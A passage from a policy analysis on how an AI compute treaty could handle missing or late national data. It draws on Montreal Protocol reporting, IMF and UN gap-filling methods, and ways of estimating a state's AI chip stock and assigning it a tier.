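Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/6*, parties' annual figures are due by 30 September, nine months after the end of the year they cover. Over the ten years covered by the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (July 2025), between 7 and 35 parties missed the deadline each year. On average, 20 parties a year filed late, in the last weeks before the annual meeting.

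The figures for 2024 followed the same pattern. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/8*, 170 of the 198 parties met the deadline, and another 24 filed within the following month. Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and São Tomé and Príncipe had still not filed. By the Committee's July 2026 meeting, only Armenia's data were missing, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026).

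The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025), from the Committee's autumn 2025 meeting, lists 13 late parties, including Cape Verde, São Tomé and Príncipe and Suriname, which were also on the 2002 list. But Iceland, a rich country with a capable civil service, was late two years in a row. Lateness is therefore poor evidence that a country has something to hide, or even that it is short of officials.

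This record is much better than that of the Paris Agreement's climate plans, but only 74 parties had filed their 2024 figures by 30 June 2025, six months after the year ended. If an AI treaty set its deadline at 31 March and its cut-off at 31 May, and governments reported at the same pace, well over half would have no usable figure at the cut-off. The comparison is rough, because counting chips at a few dozen sites may be quicker than adding up every refrigerant dealer's imports. Still, the first few years probably need a later cut-off.

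Better forms also helped. In 2012, more than 70 parties left blank cells in their reports, and the Secretariat had to ask each of them whether a blank meant zero. After the Secretariat introduced online reporting, the number of parties leaving blanks fell to between 10 and 16 a year from 2019 to 2023.

The online form had a box for governments to mark their own figures as provisional, and a growing number used it. By 2025, 18 parties had figures on file with this label. The Committee could not judge compliance from figures that a government had not committed to, and governments could use the label to avoid the procedure for revising baseline data. In July 2025 the Committee agreed that the Secretariat would stop recognising the label. Filed figures now count, and a government that wants to change them has to request a revision. Côte d'Ivoire had submitted provisional figures a few weeks earlier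 and withdrew them when it learned that the Committee would have to review them. It remained in breach until it filed proper figures later in the year.

An AI treaty should probably copy this from the start. The technical body can give a state a provisional tier, but if State A can label its own declaration provisional, it can file on time every year without ever committing to a number.

### Why the figures arrived

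Money is the obvious explanation, and the early years offer a rough comparison. The threat to cut off the Fund's money applied to baseline data but not annual data. By the mid-1990s, every developing country with a long-standing Fund programme had reported its baseline. Annual data came in much more slowly, and in 1995 about half of all parties had not yet reported for 1993.

However, baseline data are collected only once, and the Fund's programmes typically paid for the work, which outside consultants often did. A country could get its baseline for free and then have nobody to collect data the next year. Victor thought that these projects influenced developing countries much more than the Implementation Committee did, and that the threat to withdraw money mattered in the few cases where the projects had not quickly produced data. That seems a fair assessment. The threat is also much more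 reasonable after someone has paid for the data collection.

North Korea does not fit the money explanation well. UN sanctions have made it essentially impossible for the Fund's agencies to run projects there, and North Korea's representative told the Committee in July 2025 that it had missed its targets because of the lack of help. Yet it had filed its figures for 2023 and 2024, even though they showed it over its limits. Perhaps it reported out of habit or because it wanted to remain a member in good standing.

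The Protocol restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that haven't joined, but a non-member could avoid the restrictions by submitting data that showed it was following the rules anyway. By the end of 1995 the Committee had considered data from 22 such countries and accepted 13 sets as sufficient.

Waiting for most of the missing reports carried little risk. The 13 countries of 2002 were small, poor or both, and consumption varies widely between countries. For HFCs, refrigerants that the parties later added to the treaty because they warm the climate, Tuvalu reported 2022 consumption equivalent to 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Nigeria reported 24.6 million. If the Secretariat had misjudged Tuvalu for ten years, the atmosphere would hardly have changed. Governments also had little reason to hide such figures, apart from some commercial secrecy.

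During the years Victor studied, the Secretariat's reports to the Committee dealt only with missing data, not suspected errors, and no party had formally challenged another's figures. The treaty was good at getting every member to report data, but the ozone record as a whole is weaker evidence about obtaining data that inspectors can verify, which an AI treaty needs.

### What an AI treaty would have to change

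Temporary status under Article 5 was lenient, so losing it was a punishment that a country could avoid by reporting its data. A time limit on a provisional tier would work the same way only if that tier were also more lenient than the one that replaces it.

Under the split default, a silent State A with 200,000 H100-equivalents saves 2 units a year, or 20 over ten years without a time limit. If full Tier 2 duties replace the split default after two years, it saves 4 in total, or 8 with one two-year extension. If State A has only 30,000 H100-equivalents, it bears 1 unit too much each year under the split default and 3 too much each year after the default expires, so its reason to file gets stronger with time.

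If the parties make full Tier 2 duties the default from the beginning, a time limit of this kind would let a state escape those duties by withholding data. If State A returned to its last verified tier, Tier 1, after two years, it could bear the expense of Tier 2 until then and never file again. A strict provisional tier should therefore last until the data arrive.

Expiry has one good use in that case, which is to restrain officials, as the thirty-day limit on emergency threshold changes does in the draft on If Anyone Builds It. If State A has agreed to admit technicians but the technical body has not sent any within a year, the higher tier could lapse, because the delay is the body's fault.

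The parties would also have to stop a state from resetting the time limit by filing once. State A could file nothing for two years, file in the third and then miss the next two, which would save it 4 units in every three years under the split default. Capping the total number of years without a filing, for instance at two in any period of eight, would prevent this.

Two years is probably too long for compute, because a stock of chips can grow much faster than a country's use of refrigerants. But a state that starts from nothing needs time. The Fund's agencies told the Committee in 2025 that a routine independent verification of a country's refrigerant data takes six to nine months, and that up to a year can pass between the first decision and the finished report. A one-year limit with a single one-year extension looks like a workable compromise. A state should get the extension only if it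 has let the technicians in, because any state can easily send a letter asking for help.

The help would be easy to copy and cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The money would be harder to match, because an AI treaty might have no fund, and funding for a few inspectors would matter little to a government that expects billions in data-centre investment. Access to chips would be a stronger incentive. Exporting countries could agree to license large shipments only to states whose declaration the technical body has accepted or whose provisional tier has not expired. That could work well on importers such as State A, at least if smugglers don't fill the gap. It would have much less effect on countries that make their own chips, which are likely to be among those with the largest stocks.

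Tuvalu's population roughly limited how much refrigerant it could use, but population doesn't limit how many chips a country can host. One foreign company could build a 100,000-chip data centre in a country of a million people. The technical body therefore can't assume that a small state with missing data is harmless, and the patience that the ozone treaty's parties showed in 2002 would be riskier under an AI treaty.

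State A, which is at war, has done nothing wrong but can't let anyone in. The 1994 rule allowed a Meeting of the Parties to make an exception for a country that had missed its one-year deadline. An AI treaty could keep that exception and require a new vote each year to extend it. If the other governments did nothing, State A would take on full Tier 2 duties, so its diplomats would have to persuade them to grant the exception, preferably with shipping records showing that few chips had entered the country since the fighting began.

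## Filling data gaps at the IMF and the UN

While a war keeps inspectors out of State A, the technical body must still assign it a figure, if only to calculate the state's share of the treaty's costs. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the United Nations regularly face the same task. Both use formulas that need figures for every member, and when a government sends none, their staff estimate them. They have done this for countries in civil war and for countries with unrealistic exchange rates.

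The IMF's and the UN's methods for filling data gaps work reasonably well for national income, which in most countries changes by a few per cent a year. But a stock of AI chips can double within a year, and some of these methods then produce large errors.

### The IMF's quota formula

Every IMF member has a quota, which determines how much money it pays in and most of its voting power. In 2008 the members agreed on a formula for calculating each country's share of total quotas, and the staff have rerun it every year since. The IMF's *2019 Quota Data Update* (2021) gives it as:

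Calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each of the four variables is a country's percentage of the world total:

- GDP is a three-year average, with 60% of the weight on GDP at market exchange rates and 40% on GDP at purchasing power parity, which corrects for price differences between countries.
- Openness adds up the money that flows in and out through trade, income and transfers, averaged over five years.
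- Variability measures how far a country's receipts and capital flows stray from their trend over 13 years.
- Reserves are the government's holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets, averaged over twelve months.

The exponent of 0.95 shrinks large shares relative to small ones, and the staff then rescale all shares to total 100%. In the 2019 update, China had 16.6% of GDP, 11.0% of openness, 10.7% of variability and 28.9% of reserves. Its weighted sum was 14.6%, which compression and rescaling reduced to 13.4%. Syria's share rose from 0.15% to 0.17%.

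The formula's variability measure alone requires 13 consecutive years of two data series from each of 189 members, so missing data for 2005 can leave a gap in a calculation made in 2019. Montenegro, which became independent in 2006, had no figures for 2005 or 2006.

### Where the figures come from

IMF staff go through their sources in a fixed order. They start with the statistics that central banks and national statistical offices report to the IMF. If a figure is missing, they turn to the database behind the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's regular set of estimates and forecasts, which is filled in by the country desks, the IMF economists who follow each member. If the figure is missing there too, the staff look in their reports on the country or ask the desk directly. As a last resort, they use old data.

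The counts below cover the balance of payments, a country's record of its transactions with the rest of the world, for the latest five years of each update. They come from the 2019 paper and the IMF's *Quota Formula* (2013) and *2020 Quota Data Update* (2021).

| Source of a member's data | 2013 update | 2019 update | 2020 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reports only | 145 | 159 | 165 |
| Its own reports and the *World Economic Outlook* | 21 | 15 | 12 |
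| *World Economic Outlook* only | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Gaps left after both | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The 2019 column adds up to 188 because the published counts leave out one member. Members whose own reports were enough rose from 77% to 87% of the total in seven years, and the IMF's economists could cover nearly all the others.

When a member's reports stop partway, IMF staff usually take the last reported figure and apply the growth rates that the IMF's economists estimate. If a country last reported a GDP of 100 for 2009, and the economists think the economy grew by 5% in 2010 and 4% in 2011, the staff use 109.2 for 2011. In 2013 they did this for the GDP of 50 members. Another 116 members had complete figures of their own, and the figures for 18 came entirely from the *World Economic Outlook*. If a member's latest reported GDP was from 2006 or earlier, the staff dropped it and used the IMF's estimate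 instead.

For income payments, the staff do carry old figures forward, with a correction. If a country last reported 40 coming in and 30 going out, and the desk now estimates the difference at 15 instead of 10, the staff keep the 30 and raise the 40 to 45.

A separate IMF dataset on trade fills gaps in a country's data with its trading partners' reports. If a country reports no exports, the IMF adds up what its partners say they imported from it and divides by 1.06, because import values include shipping and insurance. The same approach could work for chips, since most countries import them from a handful of exporters that keep records.

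After the staff fill the gaps using the order of sources, each country desk checks the result, and the staff replace reported figures if the desk has better ones. In 2019 they did this for the GDP of Ghana, Moldova and five other members, which had revised their figures but not yet reported the revisions.

An AI treaty could quickly copy the IMF's order of sources, but building an equivalent of its country desks would take longer. IMF economists follow every member whether or not quotas are being calculated, so a second source already exists when the first lacks data. A new technical body would have nothing comparable for compute, and the first time State A failed to report, its analysts would have to start from public records.

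### Somalia, Syria and Venezuela

In 2013, Somalia was the only country for which IMF staff could find no recent data, apart from one component of its reserves. They assumed that everything else was unchanged since the Eleventh Review of quotas, which ended in 1998, and this gave Somalia a calculated share of 0.001%. By 2019 the IMF had GDP estimates for Somalia, and the country desk supplied figures for capital flows and reserves. Its calculated share was then 0.016%, more than ten times as high even allowing for rounding. Somalia's economy can hardly have grown tenfold in six years, so most of the increase probably came from replacing the old data.

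Syria shows how a stopgap can last for years. It stopped reporting as of 2010. In the 2013 update the staff repeated the 2010 value for 2011, which was a reasonable way to bridge one year. They were still using the 2010 figures for GDP and openness for the years up to 2017 in the 2019 update, and for the years up to 2018 in the 2020 update. By 2018 the country had been through seven years of civil war, and its economy had almost certainly shrunk a great deal.

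Variability is meant to show how exposed a country is to sudden swings in its receipts, but IMF staff calculated Syria's using only data from 2005–10, which excluded the largest shock in the country's modern history.

Freezing Syria's GDP made its share of world GDP drift downwards, because the rest of the world's GDP kept growing. At market rates, its share was 0.297% in the 2019 update and 0.285% a year later. This decline does not measure how far Syria's economy had actually fallen.

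Venezuela reported its GDP, but its official exchange rate greatly overvalued its currency. If an economy produces 1,000 billion units of local currency, for example, its GDP is $100 billion at an official rate of 10 units to the dollar but $10 billion at a realistic rate of 100. The staff judged that Venezuela's reported rates had "grossly inflated" its GDP and used the *World Economic Outlook* figure instead. In 2020 they did the same for Yemen.

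It is hard to find out how IMF staff have treated these countries since then. The IMF's list of quota publications has papers for the 2019 and 2020 updates but only data for 2021 to 2025. The latest update on that list, IMF (2025), is a short notice with two tables of country figures through 2023. To learn whether the staff still use Syria's 2010 GDP, a reader would have to work backwards from the numbers. An AI treaty should require a published explanation for each provisional figure. The 2019 paper needed only about a page to explain every replacement, and if State A sees an unexplained provisional figure for its neighbour, it will probably suspect favouritism.

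### What a bad estimate costs at the IMF

If the IMF had been wrong about Somalia by a factor of ten for fifteen years, one would expect somebody to have complained. The likely reason that it mattered so little is that calculated shares don't change actual quotas. Those change only after the members vote for an increase and each country consents to its own and pays for it. The gap between the two can be very large, as the 2019 calculations show:

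| Country | Calculated share | Share agreed in the last review |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.4% | 6.4% |
| Venezuela | 0.35% | 0.78% |
| Syria | 0.17% | 0.23% |
| Somalia | 0.016% | 0.034% |

China's figures are good by comparison, but its quota share was still less than half what the formula gave it. Its shortfall of 7 percentage points made up about 53% of all members' shortfalls. If the IMF had halved its estimate for Syria, Syria's calculated share would have changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

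Consent to quota increases is also slow. According to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026), the Executive Board in May 2026 gave members another six months, until 15 November, to accept their increases under the Sixteenth Review. The extension covered increases under the Fourteenth Review too, which dates from 2010 and used data up to 2008.

Governments can use the IMF's calculated quota shares as arguments when they negotiate, but years of bargaining separate an estimate from any consequence, which leaves time for someone to notice a mistake. Under a compute treaty, the tier would follow automatically from the figure, and State A could face inspections within weeks of a bad estimate. The IMF's record therefore shows that an institution can produce a figure for every member, but it is much weaker evidence that the figures are good enough to act on.

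### The UN scale of assessments

UN members pay for the regular budget according to a scale of assessments, a list of percentages that the General Assembly adopts for three years at a time. The scale is based on capacity to pay, measured mainly by gross national income (GNI), the total income of a country's residents. The Committee on Contributions, a group of 18 experts, prepares the scale. The General Assembly has told it to work strictly from "reliable, verifiable and comparable data".

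The UN's Statistics Division collects the income figures through a questionnaire on national accounts. If a government doesn't reply, the Division estimates its figures from other sources, so every member gets a rate. There don't seem to be penalties for late replies. In the UN's *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024), the Committee recommended that the Assembly call on members to submit the questionnaires on time.

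The UN has also had to choose between a better measure and one that governments can supply. In 1995 a working group agreed that the best measure in theory was gross national disposable income, which also counts transfers such as money that migrants send home. The group advised against using it because the data were less reliable and available for fewer countries. The data were still incomplete in June 2024, when 131 members had supplied disposable income figures for 2017, 105 for 2021 and only 65 for 2022.

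The 105 members with 2021 figures together paid 94.6% of the budget, but the 65 with 2022 figures paid only 39.2%, so many of the big contributors were more than a year late. A treaty on compute faces a similar choice, since H100-equivalents leave out memory and the links between chips. An index that included them would describe a cluster better, but it would be a poor basis for tiers if a third of the members couldn't calculate it.

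For 2025 to 2027 the UN uses averages over three and six years, according to the UN's *Committee on Contributions* page. Averaging softens the effect of one bad year or estimate, but it also makes the figures lag behind. If a country's income grows by 3% a year, a three-year average is about 3% below the latest figure and a six-year average about 7% below it.

The Committee converts national figures at market exchange rates, but decides case by case when these would cause "excessive fluctuations and distortions". For the current scale, it used price-adjusted rates, which account for inflation, for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela. So both the UN and the IMF gave Venezuela a substitute figure, whereas the World Bank left Ethiopia unclassified for a year over a similar problem.

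For compute, the equivalent step is converting chips to H100-equivalents. If each government did its own conversion, some would choose a method that favored them, so the technical body should do it for all of them.

An error in GNI can grow on its way to the bill. A member whose income per person is below the world average gets a discount equal to 80% of the gap. Take a country at 60% of the average. The gap is 40%, the discount is 32%, and the UN counts 68% of its income. If the Statistics Division underestimates its income by 20%, the country appears to be at 48% of the average. The discount rises to 41.6%, and the UN counts 58.4% of an income that is already too low, or about 47% of the true figure. An error of 20% in the estimate has cut the bill by about 31%. (This leaves out the separate relief for debt and the way the UN spreads the cost of discounts over other members.)

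Missing statistics have the least effect on UN dues for the countries most likely to lack them, because the UN keeps those countries' rates within a narrow range. No member pays less than 0.001% of the budget, and no least developed country pays more than 0.01%, which is $100,000 for every billion dollars. Somalia's bill would have stayed within that range whether it sent perfect accounts or none.

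A cap on what the least developed countries pay is probably the UN's most useful idea for an AI treaty. The parties could apply one in every provisional tier, so that a country never gets a bill it cannot afford because its statistics office failed to produce data. The cap should apply only to payments, because inspectors would still need to see a large data centre whatever the host country's income.

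The UN can also waive the penalty for not paying. A member that falls too far behind on its contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that the reasons were beyond the member's control. In 2024 the Committee recommended that the Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe and Somalia keep their votes. This did not require understating their incomes. An AI treaty can show the same leniency to a state at war by estimating its compute honestly and waiving the penalty.

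The UN scale of assessments for 2025 to 2027 uses income data from 2017 to 2022, so in 2027 members will pay according to incomes that are at least five years old. UN (2025) includes an updated version of the scale. The Committee has been studying whether to recalculate it every year but had not decided as of 2024. If income grows at 3% a year, a five-year-old figure is about 14% too low. Most governments can tolerate this error, especially as everyone else's figure is just as old.

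### Carrying a chip count forward

The best-known growth rate for AI hardware is much higher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. National stocks can grow at different rates. They include many older and smaller installations, which may grow more slowly, and a country with few chips can multiply its stock by opening one data center. The 2.5 figure is therefore best used to stress-test the rule, and drafters would need a newer, national figure before writing any number into the treaty.

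The table shows how far the true figure has moved from one carried forward unchanged. The last column applies the fast rate to State A, whose last verified figure was 30,000 H100-equivalents.

| Age of the figure | True value if growth is 3% a year | True value if growth is 2.5 times a year | State A's true stock at the fast rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.03 times the old figure | 2.5 times | 75,000 (Tier 1) |
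| 2 years | 1.06 times | 6.25 times | 187,500 (Tier 2) |
| 3 years | 1.09 times | 15.6 times | 468,750 (Tier 2) |
| 4 years | 1.13 times | 39 times | about 1.17 million (Tier 3) |

After two years, carrying the last figure forward misses about 6% of a typical country's income and more than four-fifths of State A's chips, which multiply by 2.5 each year. At this rate State A would pass the threshold of 100,000 about 16 months after its last count. If a chip count were eight years old, like the IMF's figures for Syria, the same growth rate would make it too low by a factor of about 1,500. No country would sustain that rate for eight years, but even much slower growth would make the old count useless.

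Outdated figures also affect thresholds differently from shares. The IMF and the UN only need each country's size relative to the others, so the error cancels out if all countries grow at the same speed and all the figures are equally old. A threshold of 100,000 chips is an absolute amount. If every state's stock doubles and the technical body uses last year's figures, it will put states that were just below the threshold in the wrong tier.

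Averages fail for the same reason, even with perfect reporting. Suppose State A files on time every year and inspectors confirm chip counts of 30,000, 75,000 and 187,500. The three-year average is 97,500, so State A stays in Tier 1 with almost twice the compute that Tier 2 requires. Averaging makes sense for income, which is hard to measure and fluctuates with exchange rates, but the best chip count, like the best count of aircraft, is the latest one.

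The IMF's and the UN's update schedules would also be too slow. The IMF's September 2025 update used data only through 2023. If compute grows 2.5 times a year, a 20-month delay would leave even fully reported figures too low by a factor of about 4.6. A list of tiers fixed for three years, like the UN scale, would be worse.

Carry-forward can be safe for a time that depends on how close the state was to the next threshold. If a state's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that time in years is log(threshold ÷ last figure) ÷ log(2.5). A state last verified at 5,000 H100-equivalents has a little over three years before it could reach a threshold of 100,000. One at 30,000 has 16 months, and one at 80,000 has about three months. A rule based on this formula would be fairer than a single time limit because it would leave small states alone and require new figures quickly from those near the threshold.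 But it protects only against ordinary growth. If a foreign company ships 100,000 chips to the state with 5,000, the formula will not account for them.

The split default works fairly well here because inspectors get access anyway and the carried-forward figure determines only what State A pays. If the figure is wrong by a factor of six, the other parties overpay a little for a year or two, and inspectors have a chance to find the extra chips. Using the same figure to decide whether inspectors visit would be reckless.

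The IMF's other method keeps the last reported level and adds estimated growth. Applied to State A at the fast rate, it gives 187,500, which puts State A in Tier 2. If State A has built nothing in the meantime, this over-classifies it, because the fast rate reflects what American and Chinese companies were building. The IMF mostly avoids this problem by using each country's own growth rates. The technical body would need similar evidence of State A's own growth, such as its chip imports or electricity use.

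War also makes it uncertain whether a frozen figure is too high or too low. Syria's frozen figures were almost certainly too high, and a state under bombardment may lose data centres, sell its chips abroad or have no power to run them. If State A was last counted shortly before the fighting began and few chips have crossed its borders since, 30,000 is probably closer to a maximum than a minimum.

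## Estimating a state's compute and turning the estimate into a tier

Carrying forward State A's old count of 30,000 chips is fairly safe while a war keeps new chips out. It is much less safe if State A is at peace, has filed nothing for two years, and satellite images show new data centres outside its capital. The technical body then has to estimate the stock from outside. It can add up the chips delivered to the country, count the data centres and estimate their size, or work backwards from the electricity they use.

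Researchers already estimate how much compute the United States and China have, because neither has an official chip count that outsiders can check. Much of this work comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI chips and data centres.

### Counting deliveries

The delivery route starts from the last good count:

Stock = last count + chips delivered − chips sent elsewhere − chips lost or retired

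Suppose a count found 30,000 H100-equivalents in State A, and exporters' records show 58,000 more arriving since then. If 4,000 of the new ones went on to other countries and operators scrapped 2,000 old ones, State A has 82,000.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, so sales are easier to follow. Developers can also increasingly spread a training run over many smaller sites, so an analyst looking for one enormous building may miss the run.

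Analysts know the world total of AI chips fairly well. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing revenue by average price, so $10 billion at $25,000 a chip would mean 400,000 chips. The model gave 2.54 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation through October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive had disclosed. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most 90% ranges is about twice the bottom.

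Other chipmakers' output is harder to estimate. For Huawei in 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 AI chips and the US Commerce Department projected 200,000, though the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China.

Even with a perfect sales figure for Nvidia, the technical body wouldn't know how many of the chips are in State A. Uncertainty about where chips end up is the main source of error in this method. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia checked the company's sites and found servers equivalent to about 86,000. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went, but a treaty body that trusted the import records could have credited the host country with chips that weren't there. Epoch AI thinks most of the 50,000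 were B200s, a newer and faster model, and counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, which alone is enough to put a country in Tier 2.

Comparing two countries' records, as the IMF does for trade, can expose such gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

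To estimate how many chips smugglers brought into China, Epoch AI used two methods:

- Its diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents left legal channels by the end of 2025. Analysts discounted the weaker allegations and then scaled up for undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000.
- Its resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each might sell in a year. This gave about 700,000.

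Combining the two gave 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

The resale evidence is also thin in places. Researchers at CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they called their data "patchy and likely unreliable". The technical body would have even less evidence about State A, which prosecutors and journalists may not be investigating.

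Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, which causes only a small error in an estimate of the world's compute. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and at that rate 84% of all the compute ever sold is less than two years old. Retired chips matter more in an estimate for a single country. In State A, about a third of the compute counted so far is older than two years, so the technical body would have to ask how long operators there keep their hardware.

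### Sizing data centres from outside

A second route starts from the sites that analysts can find:

Stock = chips at known sites ÷ share of the country's chips at known sites

You and colleagues used it for Trainium2, a chip that Amazon designs for its own data centres. They used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. They judged that this was about half of the total, and chose a best estimate of 2.5 million with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

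The researchers were fairly sure how many Trainium2 chips the two sites held, but much less sure what share of Amazon's total that was. A share of 65% would put the total at 2 million, and a share of 43% would put it at 3 million. They could narrow this range using Amazon's cloud revenue and estimates of factory output. State A probably publishes nothing comparable, so the technical body would have to guess the share, and a state that hid a data centre would benefit because the estimate of its total would be too low.

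Public lists of data centres are incomplete. Epoch AI's list still covers only a minority of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI Chip Owners*. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who use Epoch AI's data on large clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because those figures include only verified systems. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images and open sources among the "less robust" supplements to verification.

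The route is still useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre. An estimate for one building gives State A a specific figure to confirm or deny.

### Working back from electricity

Chips need power, which is hard to hide from a grid operator:

H100-equivalents = power for AI ÷ (power per H100 with its server × overhead)

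Suppose analysts estimate from cooling equipment and grid connections that State A's new data centres can draw 140 megawatts. An H100 with its share of the server takes about 1.4 kilowatts. Cooling and power losses add 25%, bringing the total to 1.75 kilowatts. Dividing 140,000 kilowatts by 1.75 gives 80,000 H100-equivalents, well short of Tier 2.

The overhead is debatable, though. The H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 140 megawatts would supply 100,000 chips, exactly the threshold for Tier 2.

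The type of chip matters more. The A100, Nvidia's 2020 model, uses 400 watts and has a bit less than a third of an H100's performance. If the data centres are full of A100s, and servers and cooling add the same proportion as before, 140 megawatts amount to only 44,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's newer B200 uses about 1,000 watts but has roughly 2.5 times the performance of an H100, so the same buildings full of B200s would amount to 140,000. Analysts therefore need to know roughly when State A bought its chips, even if they know its power supply exactly.

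The analysts also need to know what else is in the buildings. If a third of the power goes to ordinary web servers, State A has about 53,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity bills lead to underestimates, unlike grid connections, which lead to overestimates, because chips don't run at full power all the time. If the analysts had treated an average draw of 100 megawatts as full load, they would have got 57,000.

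No one seems to have published a test of this method against a verified national count. It is probably best used as a check on the delivery figures. In State A the two estimates are close, at 80,000 and 82,000, but this is weaker evidence if the analysts chose the overhead after seeing the import figures.

Suppose the technical body's median estimate is 80,000, with a 90% range of 40,000 to 160,000 and a 5% chance that the true figure lies on either side of that range. The range is twice as wide as Epoch AI's usual ranges for world sales, which seems about right for a country that few people have studied.

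### Estimates for the United States and China

Published national estimates differ by much more than their stated ranges suggest, mostly because they count different things. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data on large AI supercomputers, the kind of system that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* catalogued. It gives 1,079,000 H100-equivalents for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7 in October 2025, or about 1.4 million in total. The world had more than 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the supercomputer figures cover less than a tenth of the world total.

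Taken literally, they would leave Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada in Tier 1 even if they merged into one country.

The same figures are more reliable as shares. Abecassis and colleagues put the United States at about 75% of the world's AI compute and China at 15%. Epoch AI's newer estimate from customs records, published in October 2026, is 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, as shares of the compute delivered since 2022. So a list that misses nine-tenths of the chips can still be acceptable for dividing up costs, but it is useless for applying a threshold of 100,000 chips.

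The most detailed attempt at a full national total is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. It adds up 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally abroad, 452,000 smuggled in, 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers and just over a million that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million. Whether a treaty should count the rented chips towards China depends on how it attributes compute to states.

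| Estimate | H100-equivalents for China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | 231,000 | Large supercomputers in public data |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | 2.8 million (90% range 1.8–4.8 million) | Chips in China and chips rented abroad |
| Epoch AI, through 2025 | about 1.9 million | Legal and Chinese-made chips (1.2 million) and smuggled ones |
| ChinaTalk, supply and demand compared | 2.5–2.8 million | Where the newsletter's two methods converged |

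The 1.9 million follows from Epoch AI's statements that nearly 300,000 chips are a quarter of what China acquired without smuggling, and that smugglers added 660,000. Epoch AI did not publish the total.

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI agree partly because ChinaTalk took many of its inputs from Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* is more independent. It estimates how much compute China's AI models would need for training and everyday use. But the largest item in the estimate for everyday use depends on a guess that Chinese companies use AI models through paid APIs at about 40% of the American level.

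ChinaTalk expects its total to be right within an order of magnitude and would be "shocked" by much more accuracy, although the top of its 90% range is less than three times the bottom. It raised its median for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of one news story about an alleged plot to divert $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The same 30% increase would take State A from 80,000 to 104,000.

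Official figures can also be ambiguous. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article links to a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI compute as 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. That is 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the speaker meant 16-bit operations, but 0.8 million if the speaker meant 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast. One reading would put China in Tier 3 of State A's hypothetical treaty and the other in Tier 2.

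### From a range to a probability

A tier rule that uses only the median would leave State A in Tier 1, because 80,000 is below the 100,000 threshold. To use the whole range, the technical body has to estimate the probability that State A has 100,000 or more.

The errors in these estimates mostly multiply, as when analysts are wrong about the power by a fifth and about the chips by a third. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the estimate follows the usual bell curve, is therefore the natural choice. State A's range fits this well, since its bottom is half the median and its top is double.

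The calculation takes three steps:

- The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(2) ÷ 1.645 = 0.42, because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle.
- The threshold is ln(100,000 ÷ 80,000) ÷ 0.42 = 0.53 standard deviations above the median.
- About 30% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

So State A has roughly a 30% chance of belonging in Tier 2. For a state with an estimate of 5,000 and the same relative uncertainty, the chance is practically zero. A rule based on this probability would therefore not affect most small countries.

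### Weighing the two errors

Whether 30% is enough depends on what the mistakes cost. Call the chance of belonging in the higher tier p. If the technical body chooses Tier 2, it is wrong with a chance of 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(over), where C(over) is the cost of over-classification. If it chooses Tier 1, the expected cost is p × C(under). Tier 2 is the better choice when

p × C(under) > (1 − p) × C(over)

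which rearranges to

p > C(over) ÷ (C(over) + C(under)).

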